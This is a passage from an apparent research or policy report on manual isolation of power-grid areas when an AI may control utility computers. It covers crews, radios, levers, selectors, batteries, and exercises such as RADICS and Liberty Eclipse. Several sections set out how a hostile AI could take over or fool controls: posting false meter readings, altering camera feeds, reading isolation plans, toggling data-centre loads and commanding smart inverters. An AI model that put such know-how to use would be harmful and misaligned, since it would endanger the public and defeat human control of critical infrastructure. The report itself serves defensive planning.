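Checking an order takes time, so a utility could reasonably reserve stricter checks for orders to close a line, which are more dangerous when wrong. It could let crews open the lines on a printed boundary list after one exchange of passwords, and require a second person to confirm any order to close a line.

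The dispatchers may be slower than the crews. Suppose that giving an order, hearing it read back and confirming it takes ten minutes. Five dispatchers would then need ten hours to give 300 orders, longer than the 7.25 hours that 60 crews need to do the work. For 20 sites, the same dispatchers would need 40 minutes, and they could do most of that while the crews are driving. For a larger job, it would be faster to give each crew its whole list in writing at the briefing, as long as the lines don't have to open in a particular sequence.

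#### Lost telephones

All the participants in the 2017 study that use SCADA own wireless systems for reaching field staff when the landlines fail. They were less confident about other networks, because they expected mobile networks to be overloaded in a large emergency and worried that too many users would share the satellite capacity. Satellite calls also have a delay that makes conversation awkward and would further slow an order that somebody has to repeat phrase by phrase.

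If no telephone or radio works, messengers have to fetch the crews. Four messengers, each taking half an hour per crew, would need 2.5 hours to fetch 20 crews, which is the extra call-out time in the table. The crews also could not report remotely that a line is open, so control room staff would not know the area was isolated until people drove back to tell them.

Standing orders can avoid some of this delay. NERC's examples are key staff who go to a set place after a severe event without waiting for a call, and a substation technician who opens every breaker after a large blackout. But an AI could hold a control centre without causing a blackout, and staff at home would notice nothing. A utility would need another signal for that case, such as a missed scheduled radio call. Some missed calls would be false alarms, so the standing order should probably tell staff to go to the substation and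 wait there, not to start opening breakers.

NERC's task force also suggested posting meter readings on Twitter or unlisted websites, and pointing security cameras at the meters. These ideas would work better in a storm than against an AI, which could post false readings and might be able to alter the camera images. Borrowed police radios or military field telephones would be harder for an AI to reach, although someone would have to lay wire for the telephones.

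#### Doors, roads and maps

Facebook's engineers lost time getting into their own buildings in 2021, and a crew could be delayed too if an AI controlled the badge readers. At an outdoor substation with a padlocked gate, a crew locked out of the control building could still walk to the breaker and use the lever on its mechanism, but at an indoor substation the electronic lock might keep them from reaching anything. A mechanical key at each crew's base would remove most of this delay, and a crew with the tools can cut a lock in minutes.

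Most of the study's participants expected traffic to slow their crews in a blackout. One had arranged for a transport company to carry staff by helicopter if the roads were impassable. A few helicopters could help with the most distant sites on a boundary, which usually determine the total time, but they could not serve 60 crews. Crews may also have trouble getting fuel. One participant pointed out that in a blackout the fuel depot's pumps may have no power and the delivery trucks may be behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

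Without maps, crews could miss a tie line as well as spend longer driving. If they open only 19 of 20, the area is still connected, and the last line may be carrying far more power than it should. Records are easy to lose. NERC found that planners usually keep their paper files and maps in or near one office and seldom have a duplicate elsewhere. After Hurricane Katrina, transmission planners at the utility Entergy could not enter their New Orleans headquarters for several weeks. Neighbouring companies could help rebuild a lost list of tie lines because each knows about the lines it shares, but this would not work for a boundary inside one company's grid.

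#### Substation batteries

A substation's battery powers the relays, the RTU and the panel switch when the grid supply fails. While the grid is live, a charger keeps the battery full, so it doesn't limit how long crews can take to isolate an area that still has power. In a blackout, they must finish before the battery runs down. The participants in FERC's study had batteries that typically last at least eight hours, and crews can extend this by switching off everything the substation does not need.

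With the assumed times, 20 crews can each make five visits in eight hours, so they would reach only 100 of 300 substations before the batteries began to run out. If the batteries lasted 12 hours, the crews would reach 160. Sixty crews could visit all 300 in 7.25 hours, with little time to spare. Even five crews could cover a 20-site boundary well within eight hours.

A crew that arrives after the battery has run down can still open the breaker with the hand lever, but the panel lamps and the relay won't work, and the crew will need a new battery or a portable generator to reconnect the line safely. Several participants have portable generators, and some have installed permanent ones at the substations they would need first in a restoration.

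A flat battery also cuts off the AI, because an RTU without power cannot pass remote commands to the breaker until the supply returns. The backup generators that FERC recommends for the most important substations would therefore keep the remote controls working for the AI as well as for the crew. At those sites the crew should disconnect the remote control circuit soon after arriving, before trying to save the battery.

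## Equipment and drills for isolation without digital control

A utility can avoid many of these delays by changing the wiring at its boundary substations and rehearsing isolation. Most of the equipment is simple and decades old. Much of the cost comes from keeping or reinstalling it alongside digital equipment that does the same job more conveniently.

### Switches, levers and relays

Older substations usually have a hard-wired trip switch on the panel. In a fully digital substation, an engineer can add one next to the digital equipment. High-voltage breakers often have two trip coils, so a fault in the new wiring need not disable the automatic trip. The switch lets a crew open the line at level 3, when only the AI can control the relays and the RTU. The utility has to pay for the cable and new drawings, and take the line out of service while technicians connect and test the switch. The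 switch also needs a cover, because someone could bump it and disconnect a healthy line.

A trip switch does not stop the AI from closing the breaker again, so the utility also needs a selector with contacts in the wires to the closing coil. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) describes a technician setting a breaker to local after an unauthorised command, and notes that most breakers then do not respond to SCADA commands. This is not true of every breaker, because some selectors are only an input to software. The contacts should interrupt closing signals from the relay as well as the RTU, since a relay can also reclose a line. The trip wires should bypass the selector so that the relay can still open the breaker during a fault. With this wiring, an AI at level 3 could still open the breaker, which does no harm on a line people want open but could black out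 a district they want to keep supplied.

It may be cheaper to use the test switches that many relay panels already have. These are small knife switches that let a technician disconnect individual wires while testing a relay. A crew could open the ones in the closing circuit and lock the cover. The utility would only have to mark the right switches in advance, but a crew that opened the wrong ones could disconnect the line's protection.

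The hand lever on the breaker's mechanism is the last resort at every level. Keeping it on new breakers costs little if the utility asks for it when ordering. It costs more to train people to use the lever safely and to store any detachable levers where a crew can find them.

An electromechanical backup relay protects the crew when they later close a line and cannot trust the digital relay, but it does not help them open the line by hand. The engineer has to set it slower than the digital relay so that it does not trip first during ordinary faults. A fault therefore lasts longer when the backup is the only relay working. Technicians must also calibrate it by hand, and fewer of them now know how.

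### Radios, paper and assigned crews

Independent voice radio is the main answer to level 4, but many radio systems are less independent than they seem. A modern system may carry calls between its masts over the company's data network and rely on a central computer to assign channels, and an AI could hold both. Handheld radios that transmit directly to each other avoid this problem, but in a city their range may be only a few kilometres. A utility can extend the range with stand-alone repeaters on hills or tall buildings, each with its own battery. It must then maintain the masts and test the radios regularly.

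Printed switching plans are useful from level 1, since an AI cannot alter paper in a locked cabinet. Each plan should list the boundary breakers, the order in which to open them, and the test switches to pull. Someone has to replace every copy when the grid changes, because an old plan may omit a new tie line.

Printing the isolation plan does not keep it secret if the file is also on the utility's network. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Case Study* (2020), a training case set in the invented country of Baltavia, lists documents that its fictional attackers would want, including the procedure for isolating a substation and the on-call duty list, both stored on the utility's file server. An AI that controlled the office network could read these files and know where the crews were going. A utility could write its plan on a computer that has never been on the network, but it would be safer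 to assume that the AI knows the plan and make sure it works anyway.

Assigning crews to boundary substations in advance saves time from level 2 onwards, but at level 4 it works only if the crews have a standing order to go without a call. For 20 sites with two people each, two one-day drills a year take 80 working days, or only about a third of one employee's year. Keeping 40 people on call at all times costs much more. If each person is on call one week in four, the utility needs 160 people, which equals the number of substation repairers in all of Minnesota.

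| Measure | Level of control it answers | What could defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired trip switch | 3 | A flat battery or cut wires | Cable, and an outage to fit it |
| Selector in the closing wires | 2 and 3 | A second closing path that bypasses it | Rewiring and testing |
| Mechanical trip lever | 3, even with a flat battery | A jammed mechanism or low gas | Training |
| Electromechanical backup relay | 3 | A flat battery or poor calibration | Panel space and regular testing |
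| Independent voice radio | 4 | Jamming, or a hidden link to the company network | Masts, batteries and upkeep |
| Printed switching plan | 1 | Changes to the grid since printing | Keeping every copy current |
| Assigned crews | 2, or 4 with a standing order | Illness, distance or blocked roads | On-call pay |

### Choosing where to spend the money

Idaho National Laboratory's method for choosing what to protect is called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A company starts from the outcomes it could not tolerate rather than from a list of software flaws. It then maps the systems involved in each outcome, works out how an attacker would cause it, and changes the engineering so the attack fails or does less damage.

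In the Baltavia case, the utility scores possible attacks by how many systems they affect, how long the outage lasts, and how far staff can trust the grid afterwards. Each criterion gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, and the weights are 1, 3 and 2 respectively. An attack that only opens the lines at one substation gets one point on each criterion, for a total of 6 out of 30, because service would return within two hours.

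In the attack that the case describes in detail, the attacker first stops the substation's battery from charging properly, hides this from the operators, and then opens the lines. A drained battery can take 24 hours to recover to a usable voltage. Workers need an average of three hours or more to travel to a substation and prepare for the work, and cost cutting has left Baltavia with enough line workers for only a few sites at a time.

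Idaho National Laboratory recommends taking the battery charger off the network and sending its alarms over separate wires. The charger should also draw one of its supplies from upstream of any switch the substation's own controller can open. Staff should check the voltage regularly and keep local manual controls and a separate communication system available at all hours. The laboratory concedes that, as long as the equipment remains programmable, complete protection is unlikely "short of replacing automated controllers with purely electromechanical devices".

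That sentence supports using analog backups, although it concerns only one attack on one kind of equipment. The hard-wired trip switch and the electromechanical relay both depend on the battery, so a utility that installs them should also put a plain voltmeter on the battery.

### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The US Congress took up non-digital backups after the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Senators introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016. In its report on a later version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources observed that the Ukrainian attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

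The bill set up a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with companies that volunteered. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports to Congress. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that the solutions to study and test would include "analog and nondigital control systems". The U.S. Senate passed the bill in June 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, in *Senate Report 115-246*, would have required the Secretary of Energy to tell Congress how feasible each method was.

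The published results are mostly documents. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) says people from 35 organisations took part in the task force. They described 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, drew up a model network design for the electricity industry, and put more than 75 security standards into a searchable table. They also wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the department released in June 2022. The strategy recommends teaching engineers to use a system's physical design to limit the damage from an attack.

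These are useful, but none is a trial of a hard-wired or manual control at a working substation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*, a web page of the group's publications, doesn't list one either. A trial could have taken place without being published, because the department's list is incomplete and, under the 2019 bill, information that companies shared was exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Ten million dollars would not have paid for many trials. Participants may have learned from the pilot, but other utilities have no public figures from it on what analog backups cost or how well they work.

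### Plum Island

The best tests of a grid with untrustworthy computers took place on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. The US defence research agency DARPA ran seven exercises there and in laboratories for RADICS, a programme that developed tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, puts the programme's initial funding at $77 million.

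More than 100 people spent a week on the island for the fourth exercise, in November 2018. In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month. Grid operators from real companies ran two small utilities with live 13.2-kilovolt lines while a team of attackers kept interfering. One utility had orders to keep a particular building supplied no matter what. According to Sobczak, it first did this in "manual mode", sending workers to flip switches because it assumed that the computers were compromised.

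The manual work succeeded, but keeping the power on was harder. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that a cyberattack shut down one of the utilities on the sixth day, and that the teams restored power to the building by the end of the seventh. They had lost an entire day to odd grid behaviour that they mistook for an attack. Whenever the crews needed a tool's developers, they waited an hour or two for them to arrive by ferry. Walter Weiss, the programme's manager, expected such waits to last days in a real emergency because there would be too few experts.

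The week's result is weak evidence of how a real utility would do. The organisers made the attacks harder when the teams did well, so Defense One considered it almost certain that the teams would narrowly succeed. The delays are better evidence, since nobody planned the false alarm. They are another reason to open a boundary before the diagnosis is finished.

By the last exercise, in October 2020, the test grid had three utilities, and volunteers from power companies and the National Guard, rather than the researchers, operated the tools. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) nevertheless lists the loss of SCADA or the EMS as an unsolved problem. Engineers restoring a grid by hand could spend weeks building a model of its tens of thousands of connection points. Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype program that does this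 in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Operators could run such a program on a laptop that had never been on the company's network to work out a safe order for opening tie lines, if they had correct readings to enter.

The Department of Energy still uses the island for an exercise called Liberty Eclipse. Six utilities took part in October 2023, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out Of The Box Cybersecurity Training for Co ops*, from NRECA, the association of US rural electricity cooperatives, describes about a dozen substations, attack scenarios that changed twice a day, and deliberately poor communications. *Does practice make perfect?*, an Idaho National Laboratory conference paper, says a separate site is needed because few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems.

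### GridEx and a drill that utilities could run

GridEx covers far more companies than Plum Island, but the participants don't work on a shared live grid. The tabletop part of an earlier round, GridEx VI, simulated a widespread loss of landline and mobile phones, and Utility Dive quotes a NERC official as saying it really tested how electricity and telecoms companies depend on each other. GridEx VIII combined a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* describes two of the recommendations, neither of which concerns hand switching. One is for military bases and the industry to agree on how much reliable electricity the bases need, and the other is for better communication with the regional reliability coordinators.

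A utility could test its manual switching without risking any customer's supply. It could call out the boundary crews unannounced, by radio only, and have each crew drive to its substation, find the breaker, put a hand on the panel switch without turning it, and report. This drill would measure the call-out and travel times that the previous section assumed. During maintenance outages, when a line is about to be disconnected anyway, a crew could open the breaker with the lever and test whether the selector blocks a closing command from the control room. The second test matters more, because a selector that only sends a signal to software looks the same as one that physically disconnects the remote-control circuit.

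### Disconnecting large customers in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting the load of large electricity users, such as data centres, when the grid operator orders emergency disconnections. It applies to customers who draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the transmission grid after the end of 2025, with exceptions for some critical industrial sites. Any equipment the procedure requires must be in place before the customer connects.

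The law does not prescribe the equipment. A utility may use a breaker that the control room opens through SCADA, or send a request to the customer's own control system to reduce the customer's load. The utility does not have to provide a hard-wired switch or show that the disconnection works without a computer. At level 2, it could therefore be unable to use this tool when it wanted to.

The AI would gain the same tool. Suppose it controlled the switches at ten data centres that each draw 300 megawatts, on a grid with 60,000 megawatts of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Disconnecting all ten at once would create a surplus of 5 per cent, and the frequency would initially rise at 0.375 hertz per second. Power plants would normally correct this, but an AI that kept disconnecting and reconnecting the sites could make the grid very hard to run.

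A manual backup would be fairly easy to add, since a customer of this size usually connects through a few breakers at one substation. If those breakers were inside the customer's fence, the utility would need a key to the site. Opening the breakers would not necessarily stop the computers, since the same law lets the grid operator have some large customers switch to their own backup generators in an emergency instead of reducing their use.

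### Slower repairs, injuries and staff

Manual controls need not make the grid less reliable on ordinary days, because a utility can leave its selectors at remote and switch them to local only in an emergency, for as long as it distrusts its control centre. Remote control lets an operator restore a line within minutes of a fault. If the selector at a Baltavian substation were set to local, customers would wait three hours or more for a crew. The relays still clear faults in either position, provided the trip wires bypass the selector.

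The danger to crews is harder to address, because a person at a hand lever stands beside equipment that can fail violently, perhaps at night and under pressure to hurry. A hard-wired switch in the control building removes much of this risk by letting the crew open the breaker from a distance, so it is worth paying for even where the lever works. Some risk remains, so a utility should decide in advance which lines justify using the lever.

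Staff shortages limit the number of sites more than technology does. A utility that cannot keep 160 people on its rota could choose a boundary with fewer lines, or need only 80 qualified people by sending one to each site with a helper. The National Guard's part in the last RADICS exercise suggests that outsiders can learn some of the supporting work, but they should not switch high-voltage equipment after a week's training.

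### Solar panels, batteries and car chargers

Home solar panels, batteries and car chargers are the hardest devices to isolate manually, because the owner or manufacturer often controls them over the internet and the grid company may have no access. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025) counts more than five million solar installations in the United States. Most states have no binding cyber security rules for these devices or for the companies that manage them in groups.

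An AI that controlled enough smart inverters could upset the balance of the grid without controlling a substation. An inverter converts a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, and many accept commands over the internet. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk in Australia, where rooftop solar makes up more than 20 of the 65 gigawatts of generating capacity. The grid keeps reserves for accidents such as the loss of a large power plant, but these do not increase with the amount of solar power. On a sunny day, with few heavy generators turning, an attacker might therefore need only a fairly small share of the inverters.

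Hui and colleagues add that an attack would have a large effect only with careful planning. That may be less of an obstacle for an AI than for a human group, since much of the necessary market data is public. They also cite earlier simulations of New York City, in which the city still had too few car chargers for this kind of attack to work. Stockton sees an advantage in small devices as well, because an enemy has to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout. This advantage shrinks if many devices share a flaw or receive commands from the same company.

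Crews cannot practically visit every device, but they can open the feeders that connect the devices to the grid. Suppose an area has 200,000 devices, with 1,000 on each feeder and five feeders at each substation. Opening all 200 feeders means visiting 40 substations. If each visit takes an hour plus 45 minutes of travel, 20 crews would finish in 4.5 hours, including an hour for call-out. The same crews would need about 17 months of continuous work to visit every device, even at 1.25 hours each.

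Opening a feeder also disconnects every home and business on it, so it is a crude remedy. It may not help balance supply and demand. If homes on a feeder use 10 megawatts and their solar panels produce 4, opening it reduces demand on the grid by 6 megawatts. At noon the same homes might use 5 megawatts while the panels produce 8, and opening the feeder would remove 3 megawatts of supply from the grid. Crews should read the feeder's meter before they open it. Automatic load shedding can also remove supply this way if its relays do not detect which way power is flowing.

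Most inverters switch off when the grid voltage disappears, so a feeder normally goes dead once workers disconnect it. An AI that had altered the inverters' software might keep some running, so line workers should treat the feeder as live until they have tested it. Devices with batteries may continue to supply their own homes, but this no longer affects the grid.

Crews need hours to open feeders by hand, whereas inverters can change their output within seconds. Reserves and relays therefore have to handle the first disturbance, and crews can only stop the AI from repeating it. The manufacturer might be able to act faster by shutting down the servers that send commands to its devices, provided the AI had not already left instructions in the devices themselves. People who only want to separate an area from its neighbours can open the tie lines and leave the devices alone. The devices become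 a serious obstacle when people also want to keep the area supplied. Operators would then have to decide which feeders, such as those serving hospitals, to keep connected despite the devices on them.
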